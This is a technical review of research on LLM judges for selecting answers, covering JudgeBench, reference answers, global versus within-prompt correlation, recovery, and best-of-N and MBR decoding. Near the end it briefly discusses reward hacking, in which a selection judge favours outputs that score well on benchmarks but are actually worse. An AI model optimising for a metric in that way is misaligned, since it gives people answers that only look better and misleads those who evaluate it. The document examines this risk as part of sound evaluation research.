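Human preferences are a poor standard when people can't tell which answer is right. A volunteer can compare two travel posts, but may prefer the better-looking of two solutions to a hard physics problem. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore took labels from answer keys and automatic code tests. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming tasks, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the resulting 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect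 answer from the same model, which is closer to best-of-N than MT-Bench's comparisons between models.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. A judge that guessed at random on each ordering would score 25%, and one with stable but arbitrary preferences would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 57%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64% and the 7B version of Prometheus 2 only 35%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 81% at its highest effort setting.

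Judges were about as accurate at judging pairs as at solving the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. The two rates differed more within subjects, since judging was easier than solving in maths and harder in programming.

This is a problem for a model that chooses among its own answers. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. The method causes part of this drop, because it keeps only questions that the generating model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. But selection can help only on those questions, because the judge's choice doesn't affect correctness when the candidates are all right or all wrong.

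*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models. It combines a large set of human preferences with a set of answers whose correctness a program can check, and the researchers used it to calculate 12 measures of a reward model's quality. To find out which measures best predicted human verdicts, they trained language models against the reward models, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had people compare the trained models on a crowdsourcing platform. This is a stronger test than measuring agreement alone, because people judge the models after optimisation.

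### What a reference answer adds

A developer can give a judge the correct answer to a question it can't solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studied this with 1,200 model answers labelled by people. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the work, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with the human labels. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) similarly found that models given a reference could judge answers correctly even when they had got the question wrong themselves.

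Kim and colleagues measured how adding a reference answer to a judge's prompt changes the judge's correlation with human ratings. On FLASK, the correlation rose from 0.425 to 0.545 for the 7B Prometheus judge and from 0.616 to 0.679 for GPT-4. On BiGGen Bench, it rose by about 0.05 for both judges. Prometheus was trained with reference answers in its prompt, which may be why it gained more than GPT-4 on FLASK.

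*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports the largest effect. On 500 pairs, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad answers) rose from 0.645 without help to 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of that last gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, where many outputs are acceptable, a reference made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, though this effect was statistically borderline (p = 0.133 and 0.047 under two ways of scoring). The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many.

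MBR decoding on open-ended prompts uses references of the second kind. The gains on BiGGen Bench, which tests free-form generation, suggest that references aren't always harmful on such prompts, but none of these experiments tested pseudo-references.

Judging without a reference has another weakness for best-of-N. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, including a version of Prometheus 2, on answers to 5,000 prompts. The judges' scores changed from run to run. They also bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when a judge sees them alone.

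### The judges of 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. The table gives percentage agreement without ties for four of the judges.

| Benchmark | Source of labels | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Votes by people | 83.2% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
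| JudgeBench | Answer keys and code tests | 66.7% | 81.2% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| RewardBench | A mix of earlier preference and correctness datasets | 88.3% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 95.6% |

GPT-4o's JudgeBench figure is higher than the 57% above because the judges here gave one verdict per pair and didn't have to repeat it with the order swapped. Norman and colleagues also switched off the newer models' built-in reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

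The best judges went from mediocre to nearly perfect on JudgeBench in two years, but they score about the same on MT-Bench as GPT-4 did in 2023. MT-Bench can no longer distinguish a good judge from an excellent one, most likely because people disagree too much about its answers for any judge to score much higher, as the calculation above suggests.

Norman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from Cohen's kappa, which is

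$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa on MT-Bench, the highest of all 21, is only 0.51, and they attribute the gap between 85% and 0.51 to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, while a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement of about 67%. The percentages leave out ties and the kappas apparently include them. If so, the best judge of 2026 agrees with people on about 67% of all MT-Bench comparisons, almost exactly GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

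In software engineering, too, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that three newer frontier models did not consistently improve on the original studies' judges across three benchmarks with human ratings. The best of those older judges scored below people overall in a fair comparison, where a held-out person was scored against the pooled ratings in the same way as the judge. GPT-4 had seemed to beat people on disputed items in one task, rating whether a note on a code change explains the reason for it, but its lead shrank under the fair comparison.

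Judges still have clear room to improve on complicated instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions, each with about five requirements, such as a word limit or a tone, and about seven answers, all from the same model. Scripts checked the requirements they could, and students checked the rest. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

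Wen and colleagues had judges rank the answers and scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.609, GPT-5.1 0.525 and people 0.755. Ignoring ties, they put about 80%, 76% and 88% of pairs in the right order. None of the dedicated reward models exceeded 0.2. The judges mainly failed by missing broken requirements, and they checked style requirements less accurately than objective ones. They also did worse when the answers were better, which suggests that ranking will get harder as generating models improve. Scores on this benchmark predicted a judge's best-of-N performance better than scores on older benchmarks did.

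Not every test of instruction-following has human labels. In the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers to each of 160 prompts, and Wen and colleagues list the labels as synthetic. The prompts cover requirements that a program can verify, so a high score is evidence about a judge's grasp of correctness but little evidence about its taste.

### Which people?

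When human ratings are the target, the raters' own disagreement limits how high a correlation can go. If the ratings of two people have a correlation of $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

and even a perfect judge can't be expected to exceed a correlation of $\sqrt{R_k}$ with that average. With $R_1 = 0.5$, the limit is 0.71 against one rater and 0.87 against the average of three. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 could therefore be close to the limit or well below it, depending on how many people rated each answer.

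Averaging ratings can also hide disagreement. In an example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the answer omitted the decisive section of the law, while the one who gave 7 considered the section implicit in the reasoning. Three LLM judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, which are close to the human average of 5.3 but not to any individual examiner's score.

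Different groups of people can want different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that both three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd. Between the smallest judge and one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

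Random noise doesn't explain the gap, because each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's scores depended partly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. These ratings would be a poor target for selection, because all the candidates for one prompt summarize the same article.

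Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite pattern on graded tasks, where every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. Their comparison is between different datasets, whereas Narayanan's uses the same summaries for both groups and is therefore cleaner. But Narayanan's covers only one dataset and one family of judges, and the experts had seen each other's scores before giving their final ratings, while the crowdworkers had not. Neither study supports a general rule about whether LLM judges agree more with experts or with non-experts.

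## Whether judges can rank several answers to the same prompt

As Landesberg's example of four candidates suggested, a judge can have a good global correlation (calculated over the pooled answers to all prompts) but be unable to rank the answers to any one prompt.

In this invented example, a judge scores three answers to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

| Prompt | Answer | People | Judge |
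|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 9 | 7 |
| Easy | B | 8 | 8 |
| Easy | C | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | D | 3 | 1 |
| Hard | E | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | F | 1 | 3 |

Across all six answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.86 with people's scores. But the judge ranks the three answers to each prompt in the reverse of people's order, so best-of-three would return the worst answer for both prompts.

### Separating the two kinds of agreement

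Split every score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Let $B_J$ be the share of the variance in the judge's scores that comes from differences between prompts, and $B_H$ the same share for the reference labels. The global correlation is then

$$r_{\text{global}} = \sqrt{B_J B_H}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_J)(1-B_H)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ the correlation of the deviations. In the example, 93% of the variance lies between prompts in both columns, so the global correlation is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × (−1) = 0.86. When prompts differ much more than the answers to each prompt do, the within-prompt term hardly matters.

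Some newer benchmarks avoid the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for example, computes agreement among the answers to each prompt, then averages across prompts.

Recovery measures the outcome of selection directly:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

The three terms are the average quality, over all prompts, of the judge's pick, a random pick and the best candidate. Recovery is 100% for a perfect judge, 0% for a judge that picks at random, and negative for a judge that prefers bad answers. In the earlier five-answer table, it was 21%.

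### Best-of-four on Chatbot Arena prompts

Landesberg's March 2026 study is the most direct test of this distinction. Its reference labels almost certainly came from a model, because *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data. That dataset has 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each answered by five systems, and its reference labels are GPT-5's scores for every answer from 0 to 100. The results below therefore show how well judges agree with GPT-5 rather than with people.

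It is less clear which model was the main judge. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5, but the 2026 study refers to a GPT-5 judge. GPT-4.1 nano seems more likely because, in a separate test against GPT-5.2's scores, it had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, both close to the main results. However, its recovery in that test was only 2%, whereas GPT-5 recovered 79.8% as the judge in a small pilot.

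The four candidates for each prompt came from similar systems. If the data are the same, two were separate samples from Llama 3.3 70B, one came from that model with a different system prompt, and one came from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge's global correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but its within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. It gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairs. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 23.2%).

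Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, the judge's ability to rank candidates for the same prompt therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the global correlation of 0.47. If the judge tracked differences between prompts equally well, the global correlation would still be 0.41 with random rankings of each prompt's candidates, and only 0.63 with perfect rankings.

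The same weakness does not necessarily harm a leaderboard. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, averaging GPT-4.1 nano's raw scores put two systems in the right order 90.9% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because one of the five systems gave deliberately bad answers.

Adding answers from the deliberately bad system to the best-of-N test raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Both rose because the judge avoided an obviously bad answer; it was no better at distinguishing the four similar ones. Recovery is therefore informative about real use only if the test candidates resemble those a system would generate.

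Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg converted each judge's scores into predicted reference scores using a fitted curve that never decreases. This improved global correlations by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Such a curve can't reverse the order of two candidates, so it has almost no effect on which one wins.

### Stronger judges and human labels

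Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower for every judge, but GPT-5.2 still captured most of the available gain. Part of its lead may come from having preferences similar to GPT-5's, if GPT-5 also supplied these labels. Low recovery therefore depends on the judge and task, so the 21.0% figure shouldn't be generalised to all LLM judges.

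Landesberg's closest match to ordinary best-of-N was a pilot in which one model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all four candidates. GPT-4.1 mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the standard error of the recovery figure would be about 17 percentage points if candidate quality were normally distributed, so the true value could easily be zero or 30%.

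The global correlation is also higher than the within-prompt correlation when the labels are objective. On 512 maths prompts from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, with each answer marked right or wrong, the global correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was about 30%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller here because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts.

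Wen and colleagues compared judges' rankings with people's on instruction-following and found a Kendall's tau of 0.609 for Gemini-3-Pro, 0.395 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.089 for Llama 3.1 8B. If judge scores and quality were normally distributed, these would correspond to within-prompt correlations of about 0.82, 0.58 and 0.14. These correlations overstate how well the judges track human preferences, because the annotators removed ambiguous pairs and because meeting the stated requirements is only part of what people want from an answer.

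*Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated mobile apps, compared human rankings with those of a judge that ranked all the candidates at once. The judge's first choice matched the human one in 83.6% of the 55 scenarios. But the candidates came from different models, and at least 21 scenarios included an "unrankable" app, so choosing among several samples from one good model would probably be harder.

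### How coarse scores produce ties

When two candidates tie for the top score, best-of-N has to choose between them at random. Landesberg's judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

Twenty score levels would be enough if the judge spread its scores evenly. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. More is probably lost when a judge gives most answers to a prompt the same two or three scores.

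This bunching is common. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level maths, had models score candidate solutions from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave many scores near 10. The larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, bunched its scores more than the smaller one, so a bigger judge doesn't necessarily make finer distinctions.

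A finer scale reduces ties but doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers against a list of criteria, giving each criterion either a true/false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The numerical scores produced fewer ties between answers in all eight settings. But when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its numerical scores agreed with a majority vote of three stronger models less often than its true/false verdicts did.

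Repeated scoring can also break ties. On a 500-prompt sample, Landesberg's judge had at least two candidates tied for first place 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. For most of these ties, the extra scores apparently added little information about which answer was better.

### Does comparing answers in pairs help?

A judge that scores two answers separately can give both an 85. Landesberg instead had the judge compare the answers directly and choose one unless the two were truly indistinguishable. Recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison.

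The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared all six pairs:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens for both judges. These samples are small and the results are noisy. GPT-4.1 mini's recovery with separate scores was 43.6% on the 500-prompt sample but only 26.2% here. Still, the results don't support assuming that a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets. One possible reason is that six calls show each pair in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position would go uncorrected. Each of the four candidates can also win at most three comparisons, so ties can return.

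Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found that pairwise judging did better than separate ratings on seven of eight datasets. Their benchmark, JETTS, showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. The separate ratings used a scale of only 1 to 5, and the most lenient judges gave all ten candidates the same high score. The separate ratings were therefore a weaker baseline than in Landesberg's test, where the scale ran to 100. Pairwise judging also took 90 judge calls per prompt instead of ten, because ten candidates make 45 pairs and each pair was judged twice.

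### Ten candidates from the same model

JETTS is also a larger test of selection itself. Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from up to eight generating models. For each prompt, a model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and nine by sampling at temperature 1. Most of the scoring relied on correctness checks, such as known answers for maths and automatic tests for code.

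Their measure, normalised helpfulness, resembles recovery but uses greedy decoding as its zero point:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here $p$ is average performance on the task. A judge with a negative $h$ does worse than returning the greedy answer. The last column of the table below converts average $h$ to recovery. This conversion is approximate because $h$ is averaged over many datasets and generators.

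| Selection method | Normalised helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 16% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | 10% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

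Wu and colleagues used the 7B Prometheus judge to select outputs, and it did better than chance but worse than greedy decoding. Most of the judges were weak, but the table also shows that greedy decoding is a harder baseline to beat than random choice. A judge can therefore have some ability to rank answers and still make a system perform worse than it would with greedy decoding.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. Judges helped most with instruction-following and less with maths, and they usually made code worse. For maths, pairwise judging helped on GSM8K (school problems) and on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), but not on a third set, CHAMP. Larger judges did better on maths, but an 8B judge choosing among a 70B model's answers made the results worse on average. No judge reliably beat a majority vote on GSM8K and MATH, where a simple program can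 count the final answers.

On instruction-following, every judging method helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo graded the chosen answers, but none helped on IFEval, where a program checked whether the answers met the instructions. The AlpacaEval gain may still be real, since the two datasets test different things, but it's unclear how much of it people would notice.

Judges with similar accuracy on ordinary pairs also performed differently in JETTS. Skywork-Critic's 8B version was only 4% less accurate than the 70B version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness in JETTS was less than a quarter of the larger judge's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that differences in style help judges on RewardBench, where paired answers come from different models and so differ more in style than samples from a single model.

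### How much is a weak correlation worth?

A simple statistical model shows why even a weak judge can be useful. Suppose the quality of the answers a model might give to one prompt has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that quality and the judge's score are jointly normal, with a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$. An answer that scores $z$ standard deviations above the prompt's average score is then, on average, $\rho\sigma z$ better than a random answer.

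The top score among $N$ candidates lies, on average, $m_N$ standard deviations above the prompt's average, where $m_N$ is the same expected maximum as in Arbuzov's formula. The expected gain in quality is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = \rho\,\sigma\, m_N$$

The table gives this gain in standard deviations of quality:

| Within-prompt correlation | 4 candidates ($m_N = 1.03$) | 10 candidates ($m_N = 1.54$) | 30 candidates ($m_N = 2.04$) |
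|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.04 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.27 gains about as much, on average, from choosing among thirty candidates as a perfect judge would gain from choosing between two. Its pick would still be worse than the prompt's average answer on about 39% of prompts with four candidates and 29% with thirty.

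A perfect judge would gain $\sigma m_N$, so in this model recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. For all five judges in Landesberg's comparison, recovery is within six percentage points of that prediction. The fit is worse elsewhere. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On 300 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.62, but recovery was 49.5%.

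The model also gives a rough estimate of the within-prompt correlation a judge needs to beat greedy decoding. In JETTS, the greedy answer achieved about 16% of the possible gain from ten candidates, which corresponds to 0.25 standard deviations. If that held elsewhere, a judge would need a correlation above 0.24 with four candidates, 0.16 with ten and 0.12 with thirty.

These calculations assume that the candidates are independent draws, that scores are continuous with no ties, and that the correlation is the same for every prompt. If a judge ranks well only where the candidates are almost equally good, its average correlation will overstate the gain. The calculations also assume that a higher score predicts the same improvement at the top of the range as in the middle, which can fail when $N$ is large.

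Zhang and colleagues' best-of-N experiment fits the formula well over a moderate range. They used two judges to choose answers to medical and scientific questions, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the results. The judges' picks beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with forty. The formula predicts that the gain grows by a factor of 2.1 between four and forty candidates, and it grew by 2.2. But the selecting judges used rubrics written for each question, and the grading judge also scored by rubric. Ordinary users' prompts don't come with rubrics, and no people graded the chosen answers.

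## What happened when judges selected answers to instructions

Wu and colleagues tested selection on ordinary prompts, without question-specific rubrics, and asked a few people to compare some of the results. They published the work in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The candidate answers came from five chat models, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model generated 30 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.3. The 7B version of Prometheus 2 scored the candidates using the same general rubric for every prompt, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

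### Gains over greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, the five models averaged a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval and a score of 6.79 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The table shows how much each method changed those averages.

| Method | AlpacaEval (percentage points) | MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
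| MBR with ROUGE | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| Beam search | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| MBR with text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |

Beam search looks for a probable complete answer by keeping the ten most probable partial answers at each step. The embedding method turns each answer into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are.

MBR with Prometheus improved all five models on both benchmarks, including the 70B models, which are ten times the judge's size. With this method, Llama 2 13B scored 23.4% on AlpacaEval, just above the 22.8% that Llama 2 70B scored with greedy decoding. On MT-Bench, the 13B model scored 6.26, below the 70B model's 6.50.

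ROUGE only counts shared words and doesn't use the prompt, yet MBR with ROUGE gained nearly as much as best-of-N with an LLM judge, so agreement among the candidates is apparently informative in itself. But some of these small gains may come from sampling rather than selection. For Llama 2 7B and 70B, Wu and colleagues also tried returning a single sampled answer. Eight common sampling settings beat greedy decoding by 0.4 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval. The setting most like a random pick from the 30 candidates gained 0.55 points, compared with 2.1 for best-of-N and 3.35 for MBR on the same two models. That half point may be noise, but if it's real, sampling rather than the judge accounts for about a quarter of best-of-N's gain and a sixth of MBR's.

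In universal self-consistency, the generating model reads all 30 of its answers at once and picks the most consistent one. The prompt told it not to consider quality or correctness. On two Llama 3.1 models, this raised AlpacaEval scores by an average of 2.4 points, while MBR with Prometheus raised them by 4.9. The judge therefore seems to do more than find the most typical answer, at least as scored by GPT-4o.

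Length alone doesn't explain the results, since returning the longest candidate made the scores worse. MBR did choose somewhat longer answers than greedy decoding or best-of-N. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score should remove most of that advantage, but MT-Bench doesn't correct for length. Formatting changed little. The share of Llama 3 answers with no list fell from 30.2% to 27.8%.

### More candidates, and harder questions

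With Llama 2 70B, the AlpacaEval win rate stopped rising noticeably at around 20 candidates, for both MBR and best-of-N. The normal model from the previous section predicts almost the same curve, so the plateau isn't good evidence that the judge runs out of useful information at that point. In that model, the expected maximum of 30 draws is only 9% higher than that of 20, so a gain of 3.4 points at 30 candidates would have been about 3.1 at 20, and an experiment of this size couldn't reliably detect the difference.

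Win rates also rose with sampling temperature up to about 1.0, then dropped quickly as the candidates got worse. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.3, so more varied candidates might have raised their win rates.

GPT-4o sorted the AlpacaEval prompts into ten categories. MBR helped most with technical writing, creative writing and recommendations, and less with coding and maths. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because fewer of the candidate answers are good when an answer has to be correct, and because judges struggle with difficult reasoning. The category results are rough, since only about 26 of the 805 prompts are maths questions.

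Other work supports the second explanation. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When Qwen2.5 72B answered each English question four times, at least one answer was right for 65.9% of questions and a majority vote was right for 53.6%, so a good judge could have done much better than the vote. But when models compared pairs of their own answers to translated versions of the questions, the winners were less accurate than a majority vote in most settings. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found on school and competition maths.

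### Six judges and a reward model

Wu and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench experiment with five more judges. The middle columns below give the average gain over greedy decoding across the five generators. The last column shows how closely each judge's MBR scores matched GPT-4o's ranking of the candidates.

| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR | Rank correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | +0.13 | +0.28 | 0.12 |
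| Prometheus 2 8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 | 0.14 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −0.01 | +0.22 | 0.05 |
| JudgeLM 33B | +0.01 | +0.31 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.10 | +0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.06 | +0.41 | 0.14 |

MBR beat best-of-N in all 30 combinations of judge and generator. The combinations used the same 80 questions and the same grader, so they aren't independent tests, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Larger judges also did better than smaller ones from the same family when used for MBR.

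The prompt for the judges in the Llama 3 rows described the pseudo-reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, although it was just another sample. It also stated that a good answer should share the pseudo-reference's content and style. These judges' scores therefore partly measure similarity to the pseudo-reference, so an excellent but unusual answer would lose points.

Tie-breaking is a third possible reason for MBR's lead, besides references and smoothing. Prometheus gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so many of the 30 candidates must tie under best-of-N. MBR averages 29 comparisons per candidate, so its scores can take far more values and break most of those ties, even if the references add nothing else.

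A test with a scalar reward model fits this explanation. Starling-RM-7B gives each answer a continuous score and cannot use a reference. Best-of-N with Starling gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR with Prometheus 2 7B, but less than MBR gained with the two strongest judges. With 80 questions, a difference of 0.06 points means little. Starling also needs far less computation, since it scores each candidate once and writes no explanation. Wu and colleagues attribute Starling's result to its finer scores, and note that it does much better than Prometheus on the chat portion of RewardBench.

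Zhou and colleagues found a wider gap with Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval. Greedy decoding had a win rate of 27.3%. Selection by Prometheus 2 7B raised it to 28.4%, while scalar reward models raised it to between 33.6% and 39.0%. Always picking the best of the ten answers would have given 55.1%. The gain from Prometheus is close to Wu and colleagues' best-of-N gain and shows how weak that baseline was. MBR improves a judge that is poor without a reference, but as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that it beats best-of-N with the best available scorer.

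### What sixty human votes can show

GPT-4o graded everything so far in Wu and colleagues' experiments. To check its verdicts, they recruited four volunteers, each of whom compared 60 pairs of answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The volunteers saw the two answers in random order and could call them equal. This gave 60 votes for each of four comparisons, with one vote per pair. Converting the published percentages back to counts gives:

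| Comparison | Wins | Draws | Losses | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR against greedy, Llama 2 70B | 18 | 32 | 10 | p = 0.18 |
| Best-of-N against greedy, Llama 2 70B | 13 | 36 | 11 | p = 0.84 |
| Trained on MBR choices against untrained, 13B | 28 | 26 | 6 | p = 0.0002 |
| Trained on best-of-N choices against untrained, 13B | 20 | 33 | 7 | p = 0.02 |

"Untrained" here means the model before it learned from its own selected answers, an experiment described below. The sign test is an addition to the published results. It drops the draws and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For MBR against greedy decoding, 28 votes were decisive, and

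$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{28}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.18$$

A split this uneven would therefore turn up in nearly one experiment in five even if people had no preference. Wins exceeded losses by 13 percentage points (30.0% against 16.7%), with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −4 to +30. The votes are good evidence against a large harm, but they are compatible both with no benefit and with a benefit large enough that most developers would want it. If the true split matched the observed one, an experiment would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

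The sample is also too small to tell the two selection methods apart, so the claim that MBR beats best-of-N rests on GPT-4o's grades. MBR's lead over greedy decoding was 10 points larger than best-of-N's, but the interval for that difference runs from about −13 to +33.

More than half of the votes were draws. Candidates sampled at a temperature of 0.3 tend to resemble each other and the greedy answer, so selection may often have made little noticeable difference.

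Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They describe a form of reward hacking in which the judge selects outputs that do well on benchmarks but are actually worse, and they say their human study rules this out in their experiments. The volunteers' overall preferences support that claim for the self-trained models, but not for MBR at the time of answering, where the interval includes a small harm. The study also cannot detect the milder problem of metric bias, in which people see some improvement but less than GPT-4o's verdicts indicate. Measuring that bias would require comparing the volunteers' votes with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same 60 pairs. Because each pair received only one vote, the study also cannot show how often two volunteers would have agreed.

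### A low correlation with two readings

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the judges simply share GPT-4o's preferences. Llama 3 8B wrote 30 candidates for each first-turn MT-Bench question, this time at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o scored every candidate three times without a reference, and they compared the average of those scores with each judge's MBR scores. The rank correlations, shown in the last column of the judge table, run from 0.05 to 0.14. Wu and colleagues take these low values as a sign that the judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o.

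The same numbers also mean that the judges' rankings of candidates barely agree with GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o's scores are a fair stand-in for human preferences, the judges track those preferences weakly too. In the normal model, selecting from thirty candidates with a correlation of 0.12 improves the answer by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because noise in GPT-4o's scores lowers the measured correlation.

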